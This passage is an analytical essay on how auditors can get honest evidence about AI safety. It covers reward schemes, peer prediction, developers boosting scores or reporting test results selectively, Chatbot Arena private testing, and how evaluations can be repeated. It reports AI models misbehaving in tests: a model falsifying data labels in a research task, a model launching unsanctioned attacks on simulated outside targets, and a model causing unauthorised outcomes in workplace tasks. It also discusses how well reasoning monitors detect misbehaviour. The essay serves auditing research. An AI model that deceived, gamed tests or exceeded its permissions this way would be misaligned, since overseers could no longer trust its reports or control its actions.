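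A search can also fail through bad luck even when a signal exists. If a search finds an existing signal only half the time, Strulovici doubles the payments. The method still works if each signal decays at a steady rate, as long as the chance of finding another stays above some fixed level.

Sometimes nobody knows whether the evidence will run out. For example, an auditor may test an AI model without knowing whether the developer will keep that version available to later auditors. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the supply is unlimited and a 70% chance that it contains exactly two signals. Then there are certainly at least two signals, and the chance of having at least three is 30%, as is the chance of having at least a million.

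After two discoveries, the chance of a third is 30%, and a third would prove that the supply is unlimited. In general, F^k never falls below the chance that the supply is unlimited. The chance of finding more evidence therefore never falls towards zero, as Strulovici's construction requires, and the impossibility result for supplies with a known maximum doesn't apply.

This permits learning but doesn't guarantee it. Lemma 1 still applies, so nobody searches if the chance that evidence remains is below c/R. Suppose this threshold is 5%, and there is a 1% chance that the supply is unlimited and a 99% chance that there is no evidence. Then nobody will search. If the alternative to an unlimited supply is a few signals instead of none, the same problem can arise once investigators have used them up, and earlier investigators may foresee this. Larger rewards would lower the threshold, but someone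 has to be able to pay them.

### The organiser's part

Since the payments depend only on public reports, anyone can check the organiser's arithmetic. But perfect enforcement is still an assumption, and a real organiser may be unable to collect a fine or may refuse to pay a reward. A developer that paid its own auditors this way would least want to pay the largest rewards, because they would go to auditors who correctly overturned a favourable consensus about its system.

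The organiser also has to know how accurate the signals are and what people believed at the start, because p depends on both. If it overrates a test, inventing a report can be more profitable than searching honestly. Suppose it sets the payments for a test that is right 70% of the time, with a fine of 6.25c, but the test is right only 60% of the time. The first investigator can then earn about 0.46c on average by inventing a report, while searching honestly loses about 0.28c after the cost of the search.

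### When everyone writes the same thing

Suppose that every investigator writes "H" without searching and expects the others to do the same. In the two-report example, the first collects 0.468Q, and the second ends the chain and gets nothing. Neither would gain by searching and reporting "L", because everyone afterwards would write "H" and an "L" report would lose. This is also an equilibrium, and it is easier for the first investigator, who does no work. A member of the public who believed the two reports were honest would become 84.5% confident in a verdict based on no evidence.

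Strulovici acknowledges that uninformative equilibria are easy to construct. Having investigators report at the same time doesn't remove these equilibria, since the investigators can still settle on answers in advance. He adds that even slight doubts about what the others will do may destroy the informative equilibrium.

Researchers have studied a similar problem, called peer prediction, since 2005. In peer prediction, people earn money according to how well their reports match or help predict other people's reports. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of academic referees, who would earn at least as much if they all rejected every manuscript as they would by giving honest opinions.

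The review also describes the first experimental test, which Gao and colleagues published in 2014. Online workers repeatedly received one of two signals and reported one of two answers, after seeing what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid better. A control group on fixed pay reported more truthfully.

The experiment's design favoured fixed pay, because the workers were given their signals and only had to report them. An auditor on a fixed fee has no financial reason to run an expensive test properly. The result is still a warning for AI auditing, because a few hundred specialists who keep meeting the same colleagues could also learn to coordinate.

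*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this drift. In its model, people see many grades of quality but can report only "high" or "low", so each chooses a cutoff for reporting "high". When they are paid only for agreeing, a small shift in what others do gives each person a reason to shift further in the same direction. In typical cases, this makes the informative outcome unstable, and the cutoffs move to a stable extreme where everyone gives the same answer.

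*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares two methods of paying people when a few of their reports can be checked against the truth. One pays each person only on the checks, and the other also pays them for matching other people's reports. For a broad class of schemes, the second method needs more checks because it has to draw people away from the most attractive uninformative equilibrium. Payment on the checks alone gives each person a reason to be honest whatever the others do.

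Another approach is to pay nothing for empty agreement. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), people give probabilities in turn, and the process has a chance of stopping after each one. Each person's pay depends on how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them did. If everyone gives the same forecast, they all earn zero. That equilibrium still exists, but it pays less than the honest one.

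The people near the end get a flat fee, because too little evidence follows them to judge their forecasts. When signals are right 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula requires at least six later signals before honesty is strictly the best choice. Their model assumes that people already have their information. It leaves to future work the cost of obtaining that information, which is a large part of the problem in an audit.

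Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They scored each model's answer by how much it helped a second model predict other models' answers, without telling either model the correct answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters.

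Qiu and colleagues also cite a theorem that honest answering earns at least as high a reward as any other equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs. They show that a large and varied group can make up for differences in those beliefs. The experiment is encouraging evidence that scores based on other reports can favour truthful answers. But the models answered from what they already knew, so the experiment doesn't show that such scores would persuade a paid auditor to do costly tests.

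### Checking a forgery many times

All these schemes need later investigators to gather new evidence about the fact itself, and re-examining a fabricated video or a contaminated sample does not provide it. Strulovici notes that scientists have shown how to make blood and saliva with a DNA profile of their choice, so forgers could also fake the sample. Some chemical marks can help distinguish synthetic from natural DNA, though with difficulty.

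Suppose an auditor thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that there is an 80% chance the developer's log is genuine. A genuine log would show the truth, while a forged one would always make the system look safe. After reading a log that looks safe, the auditor should be about 83% confident that the system is safe. If 1,000 other people read the same log and agree about what it contains, the auditor's confidence should still be about 83%.

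Strulovici's rewards could make all 1,000 read the log carefully and report it honestly, and later readers would confirm their reports. If the organiser mistook those readings for independent tests of the system, each 70% accurate, four more "safe" reports than "unsafe" ones would produce a "safe" verdict at 96.7% confidence.

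## What one developer can hide when it reports again and again

Strulovici's investigators each write only one report, but a developer reports repeatedly, mostly to the same auditors, regulators and customers. It wants them to believe both this report and the next.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an expert whose motives are uncertain. Experts can show that they are reliable only through what they do, so they benefit from building a record of accurate and useful information. A good record can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. But an expert can also exploit the trust that record earns, and Sobel describes when doing so is the expert's best choice.

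An auditor learns less from a developer's record of true reports if an opportunistic developer would probably have reported truthfully too. Suppose an auditor thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic, and expects an opportunist to report minor problems truthfully 80% of the time. After five true reports about minor problems, the auditor should be about 75% confident that the developer is honest. But if an opportunist would always tell the truth about minor problems and save its lie for a dangerous flaw in a flagship model, the same five reports should leave the auditor's confidence at 50%.

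An auditor's threat never to believe a developer again after a lie is weak, because the auditor will still need information about the next model and both sides would gain from a fresh start. Concern for reputation can even make an honest developer less candid. If opportunistic developers usually describe their systems as safe, an honest developer with a safe system may play down its good results to avoid looking like one of them.

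### Paying for a better score

Developers publish measurements as well as statements, and a measurement can improve without the system becoming safer. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies an investor who follows a start-up's performance reports and can withdraw her money. Only the start-up knows whether its business is viable. The investor wants to keep funding it only if it is viable, but the start-up wants her money for as long as possible either way.

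The performance measure moves up and down at random. If the start-up is viable, the measure also rises at an average rate μ (the Greek letter mu). If it is unviable, the average rise is zero unless the start-up secretly pays to boost it, for example with special promotions that inflate its number of users. The average rise is then:

a × μ

Here a runs from 0, for no boosting, to 1, for a perfect imitation of a viable start-up. Boosting changes the start-up's measured performance without making the business more viable. A developer would do something similar if it quietly trained an unsafe system to do well on the tests its regulator follows, without making the system safer outside those tests. The model doesn't cover work that makes the system safer, because an unviable start-up can't become viable in it.

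The investor learns from the difference between the two average rates, which boosting shrinks to (1 − a) × μ. The time she needs to reach a given level of confidence is proportional to 1/(1 − a)². She needs four times as long if an unviable start-up imitates a viable one at half strength, and a hundred times as long if it does so at 90% strength.

The imitation is never perfect, because if the investor expected perfect imitation, she would ignore the measure, and boosting it would waste money.

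In the example that Ekmekci and colleagues plot, the investor would leave at a 50% chance that the start-up is unviable if she expected no more information. Since later reports may be useful, she waits until the chance reaches about 56.5%. An unviable start-up doesn't boost while she puts the chance below 19.5%, because its funding is secure. It boosts more as her doubts grow, and most when they are exactly at her threshold for leaving. Above 63.3% it stops boosting, since it is unlikely to win her back before her next opportunity to leave.

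Boosting peaks when the funder is on the verge of leaving, because a small change in her belief can then end the funding. If she took reports at face value, an unviable start-up would gain a great deal from a better one. But she expects heavy boosting at this point, so she reacts less to each report, and this keeps the benefit of boosting in line with its cost.

A start-up that cares little about the future never boosts. In the plotted example, if one unit of time is a year, this happens only if the start-up values income next year at less than about a quarter of the same income this year.

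The measure can therefore look unusually good just before the investor leaves. As her doubts grow, the start-up is more likely to be unviable, which lowers its expected performance, but boosting also increases, which raises it. If she has frequent opportunities to leave, the boosting has the larger effect as her belief nears the cutoff, and expected performance peaks there.

Ekmekci and colleagues compare this with well-known corporate failures. The blood-testing company Theranos claimed annual revenue of $100 million in 2014, when the true figure was $100,000. Luckin Coffee reported that it sold 470% more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier, and its share price fell 75% in April 2020 after it admitted to fabricating sales data. These cases illustrate the prediction but don't test it. Both companies also gave false figures, which is easier than boosting real ones. Still,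 the model gives an auditor a reason to be wary of safety scores that improve just when a poor score would stop a release.

### Why a clearer measure can teach less

A less noisy measure may not help the investor. Ekmekci and colleagues define a measure's clarity as μ/σ, the average rise for a viable start-up divided by the size of the random movements. At zero clarity the investor learns nothing, and with somewhat more she learns something useful. But a very clear measure would quickly expose an unviable start-up, so the start-up boosts harder. With an almost perfectly clear measure, she may do no better than with no measure.

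This depends on how soon she can act on what she learns. Let r be the start-up's discount rate, u its yearly income while it boosts at full strength, and c the yearly cost of boosting. If she gets more than r × c/u chances a year to leave, the measure becomes useless to her as clarity increases without limit.

Suppose the discount rate is 10% and boosting costs half of what the start-up would otherwise earn, so that u and c are equal. With an almost perfect measure, the investor immediately recognises an unviable start-up that doesn't boost, but the start-up keeps its full income until she can leave. If she has to wait a year on average, this income is worth about 1.8u, compared with 10u for boosting forever. The start-up does better without boosting only if she can leave less than once every ten years on average.

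The investor's belief still moves in this limiting case, but never enough to change her decision. Being unable to leave quickly can therefore help her, because an unviable start-up then has less reason to boost the measure, which makes the measure more informative.

Patience has a similar effect. As the investor and the start-up both become very patient, at comparable rates, the investor ends up no better off than if she had learned nothing. She becomes more willing to wait for evidence, but an unviable start-up becomes even more willing to make sacrifices for a good reputation. The exception is an investor who becomes far more patient than the start-up. She can wait until she is almost certain, because the start-up's boosting never comes close to perfectly imitating a viable start-up.

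All these results concern limiting cases. With any fixed amount of noise and patience, the investor does better than she would with no information. The failure in the limit also depends on the fact that she can't commit to a rule in advance. Because she can't promise to ignore later evidence, an unviable start-up has to protect its reputation constantly. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that deadlines, grace periods, funding tied to performance or very large fines for boosting may be necessary to get more information.

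### Choosing between two genuine results

Boosting costs the start-up money. In Bird and Frug's model, the agent has the cheaper option of reporting selectively, disclosing some genuine results and withholding others. It can't invent or alter results and must disclose something in every period. Their example is a company that publishes regular financial reports to keep a good credit rating, but the same rules could apply to a developer.

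Suppose a developer runs a pass-or-fail safety test twice each month and must publish one of the two results. The auditor knows there were two runs. A safe system passes each run with probability θ_G, and an unsafe system passes each run with a lower probability, θ_B.

The developer can partly control how often it publishes a pass. If it publishes a fail whenever it can, it must still publish a pass when both runs pass, which happens with probability θ_G² for a safe system. If it publishes a pass whenever it can, it does so unless both runs fail, so the published pass rate for an unsafe system is 1 − (1 − θ_B)². By choosing at random when the two results differ, the developer can achieve any rate between the lowest and highest possible for its system.

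Learning can fail exactly when the lowest rate for a safe system is no higher than the highest rate for an unsafe one:

θ_G² ≤ 1 − (1 − θ_B)²

Developers of safe and unsafe systems can then publish passes equally often, and the auditor can't tell them apart no matter how many results they publish. The table applies this to tests that are equally accurate for both kinds of system. At 80% accuracy, for example, a safe system passes 80% of runs and an unsafe one passes 20%.

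| Accuracy of each run | Lowest published pass rate for a safe system | Highest published pass rate for an unsafe system | Can learning fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 36% | No |
| 70% | 49% | 51% | Yes, narrowly |
| 60% | 36% | 64% | Yes |

A single developer that publishes one of every two test results can keep an auditor uncertain forever if the test's accuracy is below 1/√2, or about 70.7%. A test that is right 70% of the time is just below that threshold. Strulovici's reward scheme could still work with such a test, because each investigator made one search and others could check the result with their own searches.

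At 60% accuracy, for example, developers of safe and unsafe systems could both publish passes half the time. A safe system passes both runs 36% of the time and gives one pass and one fail 48% of the time, so to reach half, its developer would publish the pass in about 29% of the mixed pairs. The developer of an unsafe system would do so in about 71%.

### Why would a safe developer hold back its passes?

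Bird and Frug show why even a developer with a safe system might not publish all the passing results it can. In their model, the decision-maker approves the agent in any period when she is confident enough that it is good, and the agent wants approval as often as possible.

In the opening example, 60 of the 100 developers have safe systems and 40 have unsafe ones. The auditor starts out 60% confident that any given developer's system is safe, and approves the developer once that confidence reaches 75%. Each run of the test is 60% accurate. At first, every developer publishes a pass whenever it has one. Three published passes in a row raise the auditor's confidence to about 77%, so the auditor approves the developer.

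From then on, safe and unsafe developers publish passes at the same rate. The auditor expects this and learns nothing more, so approval continues whatever the developer publishes. A safe developer has no reason to publish extra passes because it already has approval.

All 60 safe developers eventually win approval this way, and so do at least 15 of the 40 unsafe ones, even though the auditor reasons correctly. If 60 safe and 18 unsafe developers have approval, an auditor who is 77% confident that each one is safe is correct on average, but can't tell which 18 are unsafe.

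In theory, at most 20 unsafe developers can be approved in this example, because 60 safe developers out of 80 approved is exactly the 75% that the auditor requires. Bird and Frug construct equilibria that come arbitrarily close to this maximum. In these, a safe developer sometimes publishes a fail when it could have published a pass, so a pass at that stage raises the auditor's confidence by less. The developer does this just often enough that a pass brings confidence to about 70%, and one more ordinary pass then takes it to exactly 75%. To make holding back worthwhile, a pass at that stage also leads to a waiting period in which nothing published is informative and the developer can't be approved.

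Safe and unsafe developers would all have to follow this elaborate pattern with no obvious way to agree on it, so the maximum is mainly of theoretical interest. The simpler pattern needs much less coordination. A stricter auditor would approve fewer unsafe developers, no more than six or seven on average at a threshold of 90%. If the threshold were below 60%, the auditor could approve all 100 developers at the start and never learn anything.

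An auditor might also use the limits on published pass rates to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. At 60% accuracy, an unsafe developer can't keep its published pass rate above 64%, but a safe one can reach 84%. If the auditor committed in advance to approve only developers with a long-run rate above 75%, safe developers would have a reason to publish every pass, and unsafe ones would fall short. Bird and Frug don't analyse such a rule, and their decision-maker acts on whatever she believes at the time.

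The rule would delay approval of safe systems while results accumulated. It would also require the auditor to know how many runs the developer made. If the unsafe developer secretly made four runs instead of two, it would have at least one pass to publish 87% of the time.

### Developers that don't know the answer either

So far, the developer has known whether its system is safe. Bird and Frug also study an agent that starts out knowing no more than the decision-maker. In their example, a bureaucrat has to report evidence to a politician but wants to keep her too unsure to launch either of two reforms. A developer could similarly want to keep a regulator undecided about new rules.

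In the first period, the agent can't avoid revealing something about whether the system is safe. When its two results agree, it has no choice about what to report, and two passes are more likely if the system is safe. It could offset this only by reporting the pass from a mixed pair more often when the system is unsafe, but it doesn't yet know whether the system is safe.

Each result the developer withholds adds to its private knowledge. Once it knows enough, it can stop the public from learning more: whenever a pair of results is mixed, it usually publishes the one that contradicts what it privately believes. With tests that are 60% accurate, it knows enough after seven periods, even if it has chosen at random which results to publish until then. The public has by then seen seven genuine results, which could make someone who started at 50% at most 94.5% confident either way. A politician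 who required 95% confidence would therefore never act.

Bird and Frug prove that such an agent can eventually block learning whenever the condition above holds with a strict inequality. Its initial ignorance therefore only delays it, except when the two limits are exactly equal.

### When there are more than two runs

A developer can often run an automated test many times for each result it publishes. Bird and Frug's general theorem covers this case too, although they don't work it out. With n runs for each published result, the lowest pass rate for a safe system becomes θ_G^n, and the highest for an unsafe one becomes 1 − (1 − θ_B)^n.

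At 80% accuracy, three runs give limits of 51.2% and 48.8%, so the auditor still learns the truth eventually. With four runs, the limits are 41.0% and 59.0%, and learning can fail. For a test that is equally accurate for both kinds of system, the developer needs enough runs to bring accuracy^n down to one half:

| Accuracy of each run | Fewest runs per published result at which learning can fail |
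|---|---|
| 60% | 2 |
| 70% | 2 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |

More accurate tests help a lot, but a developer with its own computers may still be able to do 69 runs easily. The calculation assumes that each run has an independent chance of passing, which wouldn't be true if the system always gave the same answer to the same test.

Learning in the long run may also be too slow to be useful. If a developer does three runs for each result it publishes, and each run is 80% accurate, it can deliberately narrow the difference between the published results of safe and unsafe systems to 2.4 percentage points. The auditor would then need about 4,700 published results to tell the systems apart with 95% reliability, which would take 90 years at one result a week. If the developer published the result of a single run each time, the auditor would need only seven.

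A developer that wants approval, by contrast, always publishes a pass if it has one, whether or not the system is safe, as Bird and Frug show for an agent that can't block learning. With three runs at 80% accuracy, 99.2% of safe systems and 48.8% of unsafe ones then get a published pass, so even one published fail is strong evidence that a system is unsafe.

All these figures assume that the auditor knows how many runs the developer made. An auditor who doesn't know can mistake an unsafe system for a safe one. If an unsafe system passes 20% of runs and the developer publishes only the best of every ten, 89% of the published results will be passes. An auditor who thinks each result came from a single run would expect about 80% passes from a safe system and 20% from an unsafe one, and so would become more and more certain that the unsafe system was safe.

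### How far a developer can steer beliefs

Bird and Frug extend the analysis to any rule that limits which reports an agent can send after seeing its data. If the agent can't produce the same long-run pattern of reports in two different states of the world, the decision-maker eventually learns the truth, however complicated the agent's strategy is. Bird and Frug call this result the Manipulation-Proof Law of Large Numbers.

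If all the lists share more than one pattern, an agent that knows the truth can bring about any finite set of long-run beliefs, with any probabilities, as long as those beliefs average out to the decision-maker's initial belief.

For example, suppose that safe and unsafe developers can both sustain published pass rates of 45% and 55%. All 60 safe developers and 20 of the unsafe ones could publish passes 55% of the time, while the other 20 unsafe developers published them 45% of the time. An auditor who knew about this arrangement would eventually be 75% confident that each of the first 80 was safe and certain that the other 20 were unsafe. The pass rates work as a code, since the ten-point difference has nothing to do with safety. The theorem establishes that this arrangement is possible, but not that the 20 exposed developers would go along with it.

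An auditor who can't identify every kind of system may still be able to tell some kinds apart. Suppose there are three kinds, which pass 20%, 50% and 80% of runs, and the developer chooses one of every two results to publish. The auditor can always distinguish the worst kind from the best, because the pass rates the developer can publish for them don't overlap. But the developer can make the middle kind look like either of the others, so the auditor may never be able to rule out the middle kind.

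How the auditor summarises the reports also matters. In another of Bird and Frug's examples, an agent draws three numbers, each of which is −2, 0 or 2, discards one and reports the average of the other two. In one state, 2 is more likely than −2, and in the other, −2 is more likely. When the more likely extreme comes up about 47% of the time and the other about 19%, the agent can make its reports average zero in both states. The spread of the reports around zero still differs between the states, so someone who looks at the whole distribution will learn which state is the true one. If the frequencies are closer, at about 44% and 22%, the agent can make the whole distribution the same in both states by randomising carefully.

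The theorem also covers agents that can occasionally forge a result. Suppose a developer runs a test once per report, with 80% accuracy, and can forge the result in a random share q of cases. A safe developer's pass rate can then be as low as 0.8 × (1 − q), and an unsafe one's as high as 0.2 + 0.8 × q. These limits meet when q is 37.5%. Below that level, the auditor will eventually learn the truth despite the forgeries. At 60% accuracy, forging about 17% of the results is enough to prevent the auditor from learning the truth.

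### Twenty-seven private models

A documented case of selective reporting by AI developers comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that measures how much people like a model's answers, not whether the model is safe. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for estimating the strength of competitors from who beats whom.

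In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and made public only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 by Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The paper's conference abstract adds that after the 27 private tests, Meta made public one model, which ranked second.

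Picking the highest of several scores favours lucky versions. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site's operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. The site's operators, now called Arena, disputed much of the paper. They said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, that the rules had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. They also attributed the difference between the identical copies' scores to ordinary noise, because the margins of error overlapped.

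The operators are right about the noise, but a developer exploits that noise by choosing its best score. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Arena estimates a smaller advantage, around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and more votes do reduce the effect of chance.

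The largest estimates come from a simulation and are much less reliable. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that such numbers depend on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers chose.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, also distinguishes two reasons a version may get the highest score. It may have been lucky, or people may really prefer its answers. The effect of luck fades as new visitors vote on the published model. Evidence that others can gather again has this advantage even when a developer chooses privately which version to publish. A real preference for the chosen version remains, and the operators consider helping developers find their best model to be part of a leaderboard's purpose.

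That defence works only if the model on the leaderboard is the one people can use. Willison (2025), a blogger on AI, quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was customised for human preference. More votes would have made the score more precise for that version, which differed from the public release. The operators then added the public version to the site.

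Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before testing is complete. It now requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena also marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

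Arena can count the private versions because the tests run on its own site. When a developer tests a system on its own computers, outsiders may have no way to learn how many runs there were, unless the developer made a sealed commitment beforehand to report every run.

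## Which AI evaluations can be repeated, and what uses them up

An auditor who can repeat a developer's test doesn't need to know how many private runs came before the published result. Suppose a developer reports that its model fails a safety test in 1% of runs, when the true rate is 3%. If the report were correct, the auditor would expect about 10 failures in 1,000 re-runs, and chance would usually move that count by about 3, the standard error. The auditor will instead find about 30 failures, more than six standard errors above the expected count, and chance almost never produces a gap that large.

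A second auditor can then do another 1,000 runs to check the first auditor's result. Strulovici's rewards can make honest work worthwhile for auditors when the evidence is of this kind. But an evaluation can be repeated only while the model, the test, the conditions and the auditor's access all last.

### What 1,000 re-runs can miss

Smaller misstatements take more runs to detect. An auditor needs about 5,300 runs to tell a true failure rate of 1.5% from a reported 1%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Rare failures are even harder to measure, because most samples contain none.

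| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 re-runs show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 |

One failure in 100,000 may sound negligible, but a model that handles a million requests a day would fail about ten times daily.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Apollo Research gave the model a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were enough to detect the behavior in Sol, but if Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no false labels.

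These figures assume that the runs are independent. Many evaluations run each scenario several times, and a model that fails a scenario once is more likely to fail it again. This matters little when an auditor re-runs the developer's own scenarios, because both have tested the model on the same ones, but it matters a lot when the auditor writes new ones. If an auditor runs 100 new scenarios ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, those 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the gap between 1% and 3% shrinks to 2.7 standard errors.

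### Keeping the same model

Repeating an evaluation requires the model that produced the original result. Once a developer withdraws that version, outsiders can run it only if they have already downloaded its weights.

An announced withdrawal date limits how many audits of a model can follow one another. If each audit takes a month and the model will be withdrawn in a year, at most twelve are possible. Unless something else will reveal the truth, the last auditor is in the same position as the laboratory with sample B. The outlook is better if the developer might withdraw the model at any time, with a 10% chance between one audit and the next, because Strulovici's rewards can still work under a steady risk. Charnock and colleagues' proposal to keep old versions available to evaluators would replace the deadline with a risk that the developer breaks its promise.

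A developer can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. An auditor who re-ran an old test under the same model name could get a different result even if the original report was accurate. Silent updates are also a steady risk, but a developer can remove most of it by giving each version a fixed label and leaving that version unchanged.

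Auditors who test before release often work on a version that customers never get. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested several variants of one underlying model with different safeguards. An early variant without the separate programs that screen for biological misuse rarely refused requests that tested whether it would help someone evade biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

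Anyone who repeats that test on the public product will see refusals, so they can't confirm SecureBio's most important finding. OpenAI repaired the fault because SecureBio found it. This is good for safety, but later auditors have to take SecureBio's word unless OpenAI has kept the early variant and lets them use it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports a test that ordinary customers can't repeat, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to see what the model would attempt without them, and customers can't switch those filters off.

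A dishonest developer could give auditors a safer model than the one it sells. To check for this, an auditor can send some of the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. This would expose a crude substitution, but not a model that behaves differently only in rare situations. Firmer proof of which model the auditor tested requires technical records.

### How a test wears out

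An auditor who tests a model on the developer's computers has to send the model the questions, and the developer may be able to log them. The developer could then train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would raise those models' scores without making the models safer.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 secret test items and each audit exposes 200 of them. The secret items will run out after five audits, and everyone knows this. By Strulovici's argument, investigators who care only about reports may never start work when the maximum number of audits is known. A source of new, equally hard items removes the limit.

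The new items have to be as hard as the old ones. If a model fails 1% of the old items and 3% of the new ones, the developer may have trained on the old items, or the new items may be harder. To separate these explanations, an auditor can test an older model that has seen neither set on both. This requires the older model to still be available, so withdrawing models also makes it harder to replace used-up tests.

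OpenAI has had to replace a test in this way. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Researchers keep finding flaws in browsers, so new test items should continue to become available, but slowly. With 20 items and a true score of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so an auditor could not reliably tell a model that scores 50% from one that scores 70%.

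Unpublished research is another source of secret test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes a test called Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts the results of biology experiments. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. Each result stops being secret when the academic publishes it, so the supply shrinks even if nobody uses the test.

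A computer can also write the test items. OpenAI uses other AI models to generate jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and tests resistance to them. Half come from an attacker model that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. If Astra had learned only to recognise the attacks it trained on, it should have done worse on that half. A generator like this can produce new items as long as it keeps finding new kinds of attack, but an outsider needs their own generator because otherwise the developer controls the supply.

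Some tests stop being useful even though they stay secret, because every new model passes them. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests of whether models resist malicious instructions hidden in outside material after recent models scored near the top, and Astra already scores 99.99% on one of the replacements. Anyone can repeat a saturated test indefinitely, but an auditor learns nothing from the result if safe and unsafe models both pass.

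### Using a hidden test more than once

A hidden test can lose its value with repeated use, even if no item leaks. The developer learns something from each score about which changes suit those particular items. If the developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, the model slowly adapts to the test.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with a program that controls access to the holdout, the data that researchers set aside for checking their conclusions. In a safety test, the program would compare a model's score on open practice items with its score on the hidden ones. If the two are close, it returns only the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden items. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the auditor needs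 a new hidden set.

Suppose researchers ask m questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. They want every answer to be within τ (the Greek letter tau) of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − β (beta). Leaving out a constant and a slowly growing factor, the number of hidden items they need is:

n ≈ √B × ln(m/β)/τ²

The requirement grows slowly with the number of questions. If β is 5%, going from 1,000 questions to a million raises it by about 70%. Quadrupling the number of times the program can reveal a discrepancy only doubles the requirement. The budget is still fixed, but honest developers use very little of it because their practice and hidden scores agree.

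The method needs far more items than most dangerous-capability tests have. For 1,000 questions, answers accurate to within 5 percentage points and a budget of one, the formula gives about 4,000 items, which must then be multiplied by a large constant. The method also assumes that researchers never see the hidden items. A developer that runs the audited model on its own computers might see all of them, and limiting the number of scores would then not keep the test secret.

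### The same test under different conditions

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that the wording of instructions can greatly change a model's behavior. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which the model appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

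A developer that published the 0.4% figure and an auditor who found 12% could both be honest if they tested under different conditions. A re-run can therefore expose a false report only if the developer has described its conditions in enough detail for someone else to recreate them. Otherwise the developer can attribute any discrepancy to a difference in set-up.

Test conditions can also change how two models compare. In simulated workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unauthorised or harmful outcomes 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI gave both models a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate fell from more than five times Astra's to less than three times. Users get this policy by default, so the second comparison is closer to what they would experience, while the first is more informative about the models themselves.

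Computing budgets have a similar effect. OpenAI measured how well another model could detect misbehaviour by Astra and Sol from their written reasoning. Astra's misbehaviour was usually harder to detect, but the gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. An auditor whose smaller budget allowed only shorter reasoning could get a less reassuring result for that reason alone.

Set-up mistakes can also make an auditor's results differ from a developer's. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected its results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had configured the test wrongly. An auditor who had re-run the test correctly before the correction would have found a discrepancy caused by a mistake rather than by deception.

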